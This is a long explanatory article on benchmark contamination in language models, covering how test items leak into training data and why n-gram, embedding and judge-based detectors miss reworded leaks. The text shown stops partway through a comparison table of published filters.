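# What benchmark contamination detectors miss, and why

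## What is benchmark contamination, and what does a detector look for?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, and a language model's score is the share it answers correctly. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes benchmarks as "standardized tests" for artificial intelligence. Like any exam, they depend on the test-taker not having seen the questions beforehand. Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test items or material that reveals them. A contamination detector is a method for finding such leaks.

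Take an invented item from an imaginary benchmark of arithmetic problems:

> A ferry leaves the harbour with 48 passengers. At the first island a third of them get off and 11 get on. How many passengers are now aboard?

The answer is 43, because 48 less a third is 32, and adding 11 makes 43. A model may reach it by doing that arithmetic, or because the question and its answer were in its training data. It scores a point either way. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one of whom had access to the answer key beforehand.

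Leaked test items can inflate a model's score. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items and a model can solve 60% of such problems without having seen them. If 50 items leak and the model gets all 50 right, it scores 50 plus 60% of the remaining 150, which is 140 out of 200, or 70%. No one could tell from that score alone that the leak added ten points. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) warn in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that a contaminated model looks better than its rivals, and that researchers who use it in experiments may publish wrong conclusions and discard correct ones. Leaks can also change the ranking of models that all had the same exposure. Angulo and colleagues cite a controlled machine translation experiment by Kocyigit and colleagues, in which contamination inflated scores about 2.5 times as much in a model with 8 billion parameters as in one with 1 billion.

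Contamination has already led OpenAI to stop using one prominent benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, whose programming problems come from open-source projects that many model developers also use as training data. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published by OpenAI in February 2026, reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Models that had seen a problem were also more likely to solve it, because some tests required information that was missing from the problem statement.

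### How test items get into training data

Developers train a language model in stages, and benchmark items can leak into the training data at each one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, where many benchmarks are also posted. Sainz and colleagues report that C4, a web corpus used to train several models, contained the test sets of several benchmarks, which the crawler had picked up from the code-hosting site GitHub. Developers try to filter out such material, but the filters sometimes fail. A bug in a filtering script let several benchmarks into the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3.

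The next stage is fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a smaller collection of instructions and good responses. Increasingly, another model writes those responses, and if that model was contaminated, its responses can include what it memorised. Testing a model can also leak the benchmark, because companies retrain deployed models on what users type, and some of those users are researchers pasting in benchmark items. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and colleagues that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by evaluating closed models through their web interfaces.

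In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and receives a reward for success, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A test item among the practice problems is a leak like any other, but it acts on the model differently. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, set out the difference in terms of what each stage optimises. Pretraining adjusts the model to minimise

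−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gives it after the tokens before it. Fine-tuning does the same for the tokens of the response. Training on the ferry item in pretraining therefore directly pushes up the probability of its exact words. Reinforcement learning pushes up whatever line of reasoning earned the reward, in the model's own words, and no term in its objective concerns the wording of the item. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, likewise report that signals based on likelihood become unreliable for models trained this way.

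### The forms a leak can take

The field has no agreed definition of contamination, as *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) observes, and much of the confusion comes from lumping together leaks that have little in common as text. A verbatim leak is a test item that appears in the training data word for word, apart from formatting. A reworded leak is a training text with the content of a test item in other words, another setting or another language. In an answer-only leak the answer or solution appears without the question, and in a question-only leak the question appears without its answer. A partial leak is one where only a fragment of an item, or only some items of a benchmark, appears in the training data. The ferry item could leak in any of these ways:

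| What the training data contains | Form of leak |
|---|---|
| The full 28-word item, followed by "Answer: 43" | Verbatim |
| "A ferry leaves the harbour with 48 people. At the first island a third of these get off and 11 climb on. How many passengers are now aboard?" | Reworded, with three words changed |
| "A bus sets off carrying forty-eight riders. One in three steps out at stop one, where eleven others board. What is the total number of riders after that?" | Reworded throughout |
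| "Item 212: 43" | Answer-only |
| "A ferry leaves the harbour with 48 passengers. At the first island" | Partial |

The second row changes words 8, 16 and 21, which leaves unchanged stretches of 7, 7, 4 and 7 words. Any reader would still recognise the problem at once. The bus version shares no two consecutive words with the original but still reveals the whole calculation. The answer key contains no words from the question, and it helps only a model that can connect the number 212 with the ferry.

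Published classifications divide contamination differently, depending on their purpose. Sainz and colleagues separate three kinds of exposure. Raw text contamination is exposure to a dataset's underlying text without its annotations, as happens with every benchmark built on Wikipedia. Annotation contamination is exposure to the labels, which they think makes an experiment completely invalid if the labels come from the test set. Guideline contamination is exposure to the instructions given to human annotators, which often contain worked examples. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, use a simpler split between leaks of the input alone and leaks of the input with its label. That split doesn't cover a label leaked without its input, such as "Item 212: 43".

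Angulo and colleagues start from remedies. They sort contamination by which precaution it gets past, and arrive at five types:

- Direct contamination is exposure to the item itself in any form, and keeping the benchmark private prevents it.
- Derivative contamination is exposure to the material the item came from, say an old puzzle book with the ferry problem's ancestor in it. A private benchmark does nothing about that.
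- Temporal contamination arises when a question asks the model to predict something that had already happened, and been written about, by the time its training data ends.
- Distributional contamination involves no particular item. The model has met so many problems about vehicles that lose a fraction of their passengers that it can follow the template without the intended reasoning.
- Acquired contamination happens during the test, for example when a model with web access looks up the answer.

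Contamination counts as direct if holding the benchmark back would have prevented the exposure, so a paraphrase or a translation of the ferry item is direct. This definition is sensible for someone deciding how to protect a benchmark, but less useful to someone choosing a detector, because the verbatim row and the bus row of the table are very different detection problems. Acquired contamination does not fit a definition of contamination based on training data, since nothing needs to have leaked before the test began.

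The scheme is also hard to apply from published documents alone. Angulo and colleagues had two coders independently record which types each published evaluation dealt with. On a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on individual variables ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. The lowest values partly reflect how seldom the documents mentioned some types. Of 38 documents, 5% fully reported what they had done about direct contamination, and none covered all five types. Readers can seldom tell from a published evaluation whether its scores are free of contamination, which is a large part of why people build detectors.

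### Memorising an item and exploiting it

A partial leak is a property of the data, so it differs from partial memorisation, in which a model retains enough of a leaked item to benefit from it but not enough to reproduce it. Either can occur without the other. A model might learn the first 12 words of the ferry item perfectly without having seen the rest in training. Another might train on the complete item with its answer and be unable to recite it, yet still be more likely to answer 43 when given the question.

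Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, showed experimentally that memorising a test item differs from exploiting it to score higher. They used BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. They pretrained it on Wikipedia mixed with a classification benchmark, including its labels, after randomly splitting the test set into seen items, which they included, and unseen items, which they left out. They then fine-tuned the model on the benchmark's ordinary training examples. Memorisation was the gap in accuracy between seen and unseen items when the model filled in a blanked-out label before fine-tuning. Exploitation was the gap in accuracy between them on the task itself after fine-tuning.

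On SST-5, a benchmark that asks for the sentiment of a sentence on a five-point scale, 200 copies of the leaked data produced 60 points of memorisation and almost 40 of exploitation. With 100 copies in a corpus with 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation less than one, which means the model had memorised some of the labels but made almost no use of them.

Exploitation could also exceed measured memorisation when the leak came early in pretraining. Items that entered in the first third gave up to 17 points of exploitation, while items that entered in the last third gave fairly high memorisation but no exploitation. Magar and Schwartz suggest that the early leaks left "implicit" memories, which helped with the task but did not surface when the model had to fill in the label directly. This partial memorisation is a problem for detectors. A method that looks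 for memorised text can miss a leak that changed many answers and flag one that changed none.

These were small models trained on small corpora, and Magar and Schwartz warn that some results may not carry over to larger ones. Later evidence is mixed. Ravaut and colleagues describe experiments in which Jiang and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 from scratch with test data mixed in. Scores rose on all four benchmarks, though not in step with the number of copies of the test data. The developers of GPT-3 and PaLM compared their models' scores on contaminated and clean items and found mostly small differences. But they used text matching to decide which items were clean, so any reworded leak would have been counted as clean and narrowed the gap. The effect of contamination may therefore be larger than those differences suggest.

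### Five designs and the access they need

Most detectors follow one of five designs:

- A corpus search looks for test items in the training data itself, often by matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. It needs the training data.
- A probability test asks whether the model finds an item's text unusually likely. It needs token probabilities, the numbers the model assigns to possible next tokens.
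- A completion test gives the model part of an item and checks whether it produces the rest. It can work from outputs only.
- A whole-benchmark test pools weak evidence from many items into one verdict on the benchmark. Some versions need token probabilities and others manage with outputs.
- A score comparison sets a model's score on a benchmark against its score on rewritten or new items. It needs only outputs, plus somebody to write the new items.

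An auditor's access often determines the choice of detection method before accuracy is considered. Ravaut and colleagues call detection "open-data" when the training set is known and "closed-data" when it is not. Within closed-data detection, they distinguish white-box access to the model's weights, gray-box access to token probabilities, and black-box access to output text. Developers of the leading commercial models seldom publish their training data, and according to Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, the interfaces to frontier models expose little or no probability information. An outside auditor of such a model therefore has only its outputs to work with. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, adds that another known remedy, planting a unique marker string in a benchmark so that leaks can be traced, must be done before publication and does not help benchmarks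 already in use.

### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

A detector can miss a leak, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging a clean item or benchmark. Most detectors output a score, so the balance between these two errors depends on the threshold the auditor sets.

Suppose a detector rates eight items for suspiciousness on a scale from 0 to 10. The four seen items get 9, 7, 6 and 3, and the four unseen items get 8, 5, 2 and 1. An auditor who flags every item rated 6 or higher catches three of the four seen items, misses the one rated 3, and wrongly flags the unseen item rated 8. Raising the threshold to 9 removes the false alarm but increases the number of missed items from one to three.

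AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random seen item above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. The eight items make 16 pairs of one seen and one unseen item. The seen item rated 9 outranks all four unseen ones, those rated 7 and 6 outrank three each, and the one rated 3 outranks two. The detector therefore ranks 12 of the 16 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 75%.

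AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so two detectors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at the threshold an auditor would use. Lau and colleagues compared their output-only method with CoDeC, which reads token probabilities, on distinguishing whole datasets that models had trained on from datasets they had not. Their method's AUROC was 95.2% and CoDeC's was 96.1%. But when the threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms, their method caught 89% of the seen datasets and CoDeC caught 70%, so CoDeC missed nearly three times as many.

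An AUROC also means little if the seen and unseen items differ in some other way. Braun requires that a person shown only an item's text do no better than chance at guessing which group it came from. Many test collections don't meet this requirement. Braun cites Das and colleagues, who found that on several widely used collections a classifier could score well without using the language model, because the seen texts were older than the unseen ones and differed in topic and style. Lau and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, that their unseen datasets are newer than the models' training data. For a test that gives one verdict on a whole benchmark, a more useful measure than AUROC is power, the probability that the test detects a leak of a given size.

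A detector's error rate, even a sound one, applies only to the kind of leak it was measured on. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025), which proposes its own detector, tested several existing methods on different forms of leak. It scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. N-gram matching scored 0.925 on verbatim leaks and 0.40 on paraphrases. The ferry item suggests why, because a search for its wording can match 28 words in the verbatim version and almost none in the bus version, though both teach a model how to get to 43. It is less clear whether other kinds of detector fail as predictably, since training on the bus problem might still slightly raise the probability a model assigns to the ferry text. The hypothesis to test is that a detector finds only leaks that leave the trace it measures.

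## Which leaks does a search for matching text miss?

A corpus search checks the training data directly, so it doesn't require a theory of how a leak changes a model's behaviour. The usual method, n-gram matching, finds a leak only if the training text repeats an unbroken run of n words from a test item and enough of the item matches to pass a threshold. Developers set n and the threshold very differently, so one filter can miss a leak that another catches.

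### How the search works

1. Normalise. The developer puts the benchmark and the training text into the same form, typically lower case without punctuation, so that formatting differences don't hide a match.
2. Cut each test item into overlapping n-grams. An item of L words has L − n + 1 of them. The ferry item has 28 words and therefore 21 8-grams, starting with "a ferry leaves the harbour with 48 passengers" and "ferry leaves the harbour with 48 passengers at".
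3. Index the n-grams in a table that links each one to the items containing it. Benchmarks are tiny compared with training corpora, so this table usually fits in a computer's memory.
4. Run through the training text and look up its n-grams in the table.
5. Score the overlap, for instance as the share of the item's n-grams that turned up.
6. Flag the item if its score passes the threshold.

Some developers then delete the matching documents before training, so a false alarm loses them some training text. Others train on everything and report the model's score on the unflagged items, in which case a false alarm excludes a test item from that score.

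Outsiders can also search a corpus for any string if the corpus is indexed instead of the benchmark. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) does this for 45.6 terabytes of text. A comparison of 24 widely used benchmarks with three major corpora found non-trivial overlap for 12 of the benchmarks. That count covers only shared wording, so any reworded leaks would be additional.

A search can miss leaks because of how it prepares the text before matching. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a training dataset built mainly from permissively licensed text, uses a filter that deletes common English words, so as to match on content, and then cuts the rest into 13-grams. With a typical list of common words, the ferry item shrinks to 14 words (ferry, leaves, harbour, 48, passengers, first, island, third, get, 11, get, many, passengers, aboard), which make only two 13-grams. Swapping "them" for "these" no longer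 matters, but replacing the first "passengers" with "people" changes both 13-grams, so neither matches. The filter also discards every 13-gram that occurs in both the training and test splits of a benchmark. This avoids flagging shared templates, but it also means the filter ignores any other text the two splits have in common.

The table shows how many of the ferry item's n-grams survive in each form of leak.

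| What the training data contains | 5-grams (of 24) | 8-grams (of 21) | 13-grams (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full item | 24 | 21 | 16 |
| The item with three words changed | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Its first 12 words | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| The bus version | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Item 212: 43" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The version with three changed words keeps 25 of the 28 words in their places, but its longest unchanged run is 7 words, so it shares no 8-gram with the original. A search can catch the 12-word fragment with n = 8 but not with n = 13. Even a search with n = 2 misses the bus version, because it shares no two consecutive words with the original.

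Many filters count tokens instead of words. Tokens are often shorter than words, so a run of eight tokens covers less text than eight words and is easier to match. The calculations here treat each word as one token, so they slightly underestimate how often such filters find a match.

### Four rules and one fragment

*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) collects the rules developers applied to earlier models. For GPT-3, OpenAI flagged a test item if it shared a single n-gram with the training data, with n between 8 and 13 words depending on the benchmark. For GPT-4, it picked three random 50-character strings from each item and flagged the item if any of them appeared in the training data. For PaLM, Google flagged an item if more than 70% of its n-grams matched. For Llama 2, Meta looked for matching runs of at least 10 tokens, allowing up to four mismatched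 tokens within a run, and calculated the share of the item's tokens that lay inside such runs, with 20% as one of its cut-offs.

Suppose the training data contains only the first 12 words of the ferry item:

- GPT-3's rule flags the item if n is 12 or less and passes it if n is 13.
- GPT-4's rule flags it if one of the three random strings happens to fall within those 12 words, which is less likely than not.
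- PaLM's rule, with n = 8, finds 5 of 21 n-grams, or 24%, and passes it.
- Llama 2's rule finds 12 of 28 tokens, or 43%, and flags it at the 20% cut-off.

None of the four catches the version with three changed words, even though Llama 2's search tolerates mismatches. That search can skip a changed word only after it finds a long enough unbroken match to start from. If 7 words were enough, it could start at "a ferry leaves the harbour with 48", skip "people", and cover the whole item with two more skips.

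Singh and colleagues tried tolerances from 0 to 5 tokens and found that the ranking of items from most to least contaminated barely changed. Rank correlations between tolerances of 0 and 5 were about 0.98 or higher. Singh and colleagues suspect the tolerance has little effect because it allows only substitutions, so an inserted or deleted word still ends the match.

### What a large n misses

A longer n-gram is less likely to match by accident, which is the reason to prefer 13 to 8. To find out what it costs, one would like a list of the items that really leaked, and for real corpora there is no agreed list. Singh and colleagues therefore judged each search by whether the items it flagged had raised the model's score. Their method, ConTAM, rests on a quantity called estimated performance gain:

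estimated performance gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the unflagged items.

In the earlier example of a 200-item benchmark, a model can solve 60% of the problems unaided but scores 70% because it gets all 50 leaked items right. A perfect search leaves 150 items unflagged, the model scores 60% on them, and the estimated gain from contamination is 10 points. A search that misses half the leaks leaves 175 items with 115 correct answers, or 65.7%, and the estimate falls to 4.3 points. If that search also wrongly flags 50 clean items of average difficulty, it leaves 125 items with 85 correct answers, or 68%, and the estimate falls to 2 points. Missed leaks and false alarms can therefore both make contamination look less harmful than it is.

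The study compared four scoring methods on 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families, using n-grams of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens. On nearly every benchmark, searching for n-grams longer than 8 tokens missed items that raised scores. For example, 67.9% of the items in PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, had some match in the largest Llama model's training data at n = 8, but only 33.8% did at n = 10. Including the additional items increased the estimated gain. Ignoring n-grams that occurred only once in the training data also caused misses.

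With the best settings for each benchmark, the estimated gain from contamination for the largest Llama model was 18 points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Developers had often reported negligible or even negative effects for their own models. Singh and colleagues think poorly chosen search settings explain much of this difference. This is a second reason to distrust the small reported effects, since text matching also misclassifies reworded leaks as clean.

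This evidence is correlational, however. A search that happened to flag easy items would produce a large estimated gain without finding any leaks. The measure also counts a real leak as a false alarm if it did not improve the model's score. On three math and programming benchmarks, the Pythia models showed no significant gain, even though the most lenient settings flagged up to about 90% of the items. Those matches may have been coincidences or leaks that weak models could not exploit, and ConTAM cannot distinguish between the two. The comparison also included no n below 8, so a smaller value might have worked better.

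### What a small n flags by mistake

Arithmetic problems contain many phrases that also occur in unrelated text. Singh and colleagues give "a mosaic with chips of" as an example. The ferry item ends with "How many passengers are now aboard?", and an unrelated puzzle about a train could easily end the same way. Those six words contain two 5-grams and no 8-gram, so a search would match them at n = 5 but not at n = 8.

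A threshold can deal with this, because two 5-grams out of 24 is an overlap of only 8%. GPT-3's rule flagged an item after a single match, and it flagged around 90% of the items on PIQA and the reading benchmark DROP. But no single threshold works for every benchmark. In the ConTAM experiments, the best threshold ranged from about 5% on Big Bench Hard to 40% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. PaLM's 70% threshold is well above that range, although the scores are not strictly comparable.

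Short chance matches can also add up and make an item look leaked. If one document contains "a third of them get off and" and another contains "how many passengers are now aboard", a method that pools all matches counts both toward the ferry item. Singh and colleagues proposed counting only the longest match. This method found a significant gain for 54 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other three methods. It was also the only method to find any on MATH or on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. However, it underestimates the overlap when an item really did leak in several pieces, because it counts only the longest piece.

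Individual cases can remain unclear. In one GSM8K problem, Henry has to assemble 57 cars and 73 motorcycles and wants to know how many wheels will be left over. The longest match in the Llama training data was "cars and 73 motorcycles". The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones didn't. Singh and colleagues think the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but concede that one answer from each model is too noisy to settle the case.

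Another way to filter out stock phrases is by frequency. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination/Deduplication*, the documentation for a data-cleaning tool, describes a filter that ignores any n-gram with more matches than a user-set limit. This filters out phrases that are common across the web, but it would also miss a test item that hundreds of websites had copied. A model is more likely to memorise such an item than one that appears only once in its training data.

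Short items are hard to check with either a large or a small n. "What is the capital of Mali?" has six words, so a search for matching 8-word sequences cannot find it in any document. With n = 5, the search flags every quiz page that contains the same question, whether or not anyone copied the benchmark.

### How much a near-copy teaches a model

These misses would matter less if only exact copies affected the model. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) tested whether altered copies do too. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and inserted each one ten times into a public-domain book, once verbatim and nine times with some tokens replaced. They then continued training four small models, with one to three billion parameters, on these books. Finally, they measured how well a probability test could tell the inserted passages from similar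 ones they had held back.

To interpret the result, they repeated the procedure with different numbers of exact copies only and found how many gave the same AUROC. From this they calculated the value of one near-copy as a fraction of an exact copy. A value of 1 means the near-copy adds as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and 0 means it adds nothing.

A near-copy with 10% of its tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half of them replaced was still worth 0.13 to 0.19. Insertions did less damage. In one of the models, a passage with a random token after every 20 original ones was worth 0.83. Token order mattered more, and shuffling that reversed the order of a tenth of all token pairs reduced the value to about 0.53.

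The three changed words make up 11% of the ferry item. If these results carry over to such a short text, a model would memorize the item better from two copies of the altered version than from one verbatim copy, and a search with n = 8 words would miss both altered copies.

Shilov and colleagues had three language models paraphrase the passages. The paraphrases contributed between 0.13 and 0.34 times as much to memorisation as exact copies, with higher values for those that kept more of the original wording. Copies with 15% of their tokens replaced at random, which garbles the meaning, still contributed 0.43 times as much. The models trained on these passages apparently memorised particular words much more than meaning. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch may behave differently.

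On this evidence, the bus version should leave the model with very little memory of the ferry item's text. It could still do harm, because the experiment measured only whether a model recognises a passage, and a model that has learned the calculation from the bus version can use it on the ferry item without recognising anything. Magar and Schwartz likewise found with labels that memorising an item and benefiting from it do not always go together.

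Near-copies are also common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens that had already been stripped of duplicate documents. They estimated that each passage had about 4,000 further near-copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Thousands of these would have survived a filter that removes anything sharing a run of 20 tokens with the original. But passages with so many copies are unusual, and a typical test item will have far fewer. Some of the passages come from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which all follow one template.

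*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (ICML 2025) makes a different criticism of n-gram definitions of what is in a training set. As the title indicates, a model may reproduce a text word for word even though, by such a definition, the text was never in its training data.

### Two recent filters

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, documents a filter called decon that tries to avoid many of these errors. It splits each test item into a question, an answer and, where there is one, a passage that the question refers to. When an n-gram from a training document matches a question, decon extends the match in both directions and gives up on a test item only after 11 n-grams have failed to match. Unlike the tolerance in Llama 2's rule, this allows for inserted and deleted words as well as replaced ones. It then scores the overlap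 as

O = (sum of idf over the n-grams that match) / (sum of idf over all n-grams in the question).

Here idf stands for inverse document frequency, a weight that increases as fewer documents contain the n-gram, so an unusual phrase adds much more to the score than a common one.

By default, decon's final score for an item with a question and an answer is 75% question and 25% answer. If there is also a passage, it counts for only 10%, because passages often come from public sources such as encyclopaedias, and a training document may contain the source without the test item. Short items have to match more closely than long ones. Because the question must reach a minimum score before the answer is considered, decon cannot find an answer key that appears without the questions.

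*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models whose developers used decon with stricter settings. They lengthened the n-grams for questions from the default 5 tokens to 8, and removed a document only if its score was 0.85 or higher.

The ferry item shows what these settings do, if all its n-grams have equal weight and the answer, 43, follows the question in the training text:

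| What the training data contains | n = 5 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The full item | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The item with "people" for the first "passengers" | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| The item with three words changed | at most 0.53 | no match |

Replacing one word in the middle of the item breaks 8 of its 21 8-grams. The question overlap drops to 62% and the total score to 0.75 × 0.62 + 0.25 = 0.71, which is below the cut-off, so the document stays in the training data. With 5-grams, the same change breaks 5 of 24, and the score of 0.84 is still just below the cut-off. A verbatim copy of the question without its answer would score 0.75 on the default weights, before any adjustment for length, so it would also stay in.

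The K2-Horizon developers removed 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. About 172,000 scored 0.95 or higher, so most were close to exact copies. The filter's cut-off of 0.85 lets it remove little else, so these counts don't show that most leaks in the corpus were close to exact. The developers found no matches for two well-known benchmarks, the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions). Because of the cut-off, this is good evidence against near-verbatim copies of complete items but weak evidence about other leaks.

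*K2-Horizon* acknowledges that an item "paraphrased or translated will not be found". *Olmo 3* likewise notes that decon only counts tokens and ignores meaning. This limit matters more for K2-Horizon than it did for GPT-3, because so much of K2-Horizon's training text is reworded. About three quarters of the tokens its developers kept from two large public web datasets are synthetic, consisting of rephrased web pages, translations into English, and questions and answers generated from web pages. If one of those pages contained the ferry problem, the training data may now contain it only in other words.

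## Can any search find reworded or translated test items?

Text matching cannot link the bus version to the ferry item, but two other kinds of corpus search compare meaning instead of wording. An embedding search turns each text into a list of numbers and looks for lists that are close together. In the other kind, a language model is used to classify whether two texts pose the same problem. Both catch reworded leaks that n-gram matching misses. But researchers must decide how similar two texts have to be to count as the same item, and their thresholds differ widely.

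Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that searches for matching wording can miss reworded test items. They had a language model reword the test sets of three benchmarks and fine-tuned Llama 2 models on the results. A model with 13 billion parameters went from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. A search for shared 10-grams found none of the reworded MMLU questions they tested it on. In a blog post announcing the result, *Catch me if you can!* (2023), they added that OpenAI's decontamination method had found no evidence of contamination either. The MMLU models went through the reworded test set 16 times, an extreme amount of exposure, so an accidental leak would normally raise scores less.

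### Where an embedding search draws the line

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how well two directions agree:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If each embedding had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Two vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The search embeds every test item and every training text, and flags each pair whose similarity reaches a cut-off.

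The difficulty is that two texts can also be close because they share a topic or a template. Suppose an embedding model that knows only English gave these similarities to the ferry item (the numbers are invented):

| Training text | Similarity | Is it a leak? |
|---|---|---|
| The item with three words changed | 0.97 | Yes |
| The same ferry with 60 passengers, of whom a quarter get off before 9 get on | 0.93 | Disputed (the answer is 54) |
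| The bus version | 0.84 | Yes |
| A problem about how long a ferry takes to cross a harbour | 0.82 | No |
| A German translation of the item | 0.35 | Yes |

A cut-off of 0.90 misses the bus version and flags the ferry version with different numbers. Lowering it to 0.80 catches the bus version but also wrongly flags the text about the crossing time. To catch the translation, the auditor would have to flag a large part of the corpus.

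Yang and colleagues found that on MMLU, a cut-off of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while a cut-off of 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions.

Xin (2026) measured the trade-off in *What Should We Remove?*, using 16 collections of maths problems for reinforcement learning that contain 1.67 million problems in total. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training problems and test items without seeing similarity scores. The table gives the results for three collections that Xin had set aside. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are real leaks, and recall is the share of real leaks that the rule flags.

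| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% |
| Exact match or n-gram overlap | 70% | 30% |
| The same, or similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| The same, or similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
| The same, or similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
| Exact match, with a language-model judge for unclear pairs | 98% | 98% |

On the other collections, the 0.90 cut-off had a precision of only 22% and a recall of 67%, so a setting that works tolerably on one body of text can fail on another. The recall figures are also optimistic because they cover only leaks on a shortlist of pairs that share some wording or have a similarity of at least 0.80. A leak with no shared wording and a similarity of 0.60 would not be counted as a miss.

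False alarms matter more to an auditor than to a developer. Xin had reviewers check a sample of 59 problems that the 0.80 rule would delete, and 52 were different problems from the test items. The rule would delete less than 1% of the 1.67 million problems, a loss that many developers could accept. But an auditor who reported every flagged pair as a leak would exaggerate the contamination several times over.

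Some developers also set an upper limit. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search that keeps only pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.95, on the grounds that exact matching has already caught anything closer. But the ferry item with three words changed might well score above 0.95 without being an exact match, so neither step would flag it.

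### Adding a judge

A language model could check every pair of test item and training text, but a benchmark of 200 items and a corpus of a million texts make 200 million pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore use an embedding search to pick the k training texts closest to each test item, then use a strong language model, GPT-4 in their experiments, to check whether any of them is a rewording.

The judge was tested on questions from three MMLU subjects, with 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs. Its F1 was between 0.94 and 0.97 on English rewordings, where 10-gram matching scored 0. But random pairs make the test easy, because the judge seldom has to tell a reworded question from a different one built on the same template.

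The method also found leaks in real datasets. CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, contained rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems. The MATH benchmark has leakage between its own training and test sets. The test set includes "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and the training set includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?"

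For CodeAlpaca, Yang and colleagues set k to 1, so GPT-4 checked only the closest match for each problem. It could reject a bad match, but it could not detect a duplicate that the embedding search ranked lower. This can miss many duplicates. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3 for duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of the problems, but 76% had a duplicate somewhere among the 100 closest matches in each dataset.

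Developers have started to use this two-step design. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a filter that shortlists candidates with two similarity measures and passes them to a judge. It checks the data for the later training stages against 30 benchmarks. The filter in *K2-Horizon* checks all the training data against 208 benchmarks, but it matches only wording.

### What a search of Olmo 3's data found

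Spiesberger and colleagues call a training text a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. They embedded all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They then took 100 close matches from each of five datasets for every item in CodeForces and in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. One model judged each pair, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs that the first had flagged.

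Every MBPP item had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The researchers found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries in which the model has to name the culprit. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles, they found verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test set in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo developers have since fixed that error.

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published filters on the CodeForces and MBPP duplicates and recorded the share of pairs each would have removed:

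| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram overlap | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full filter | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Estimated word overlap plus 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Search for copied code | not run | 0.21% |
| Embeddings made for code, cut-off 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
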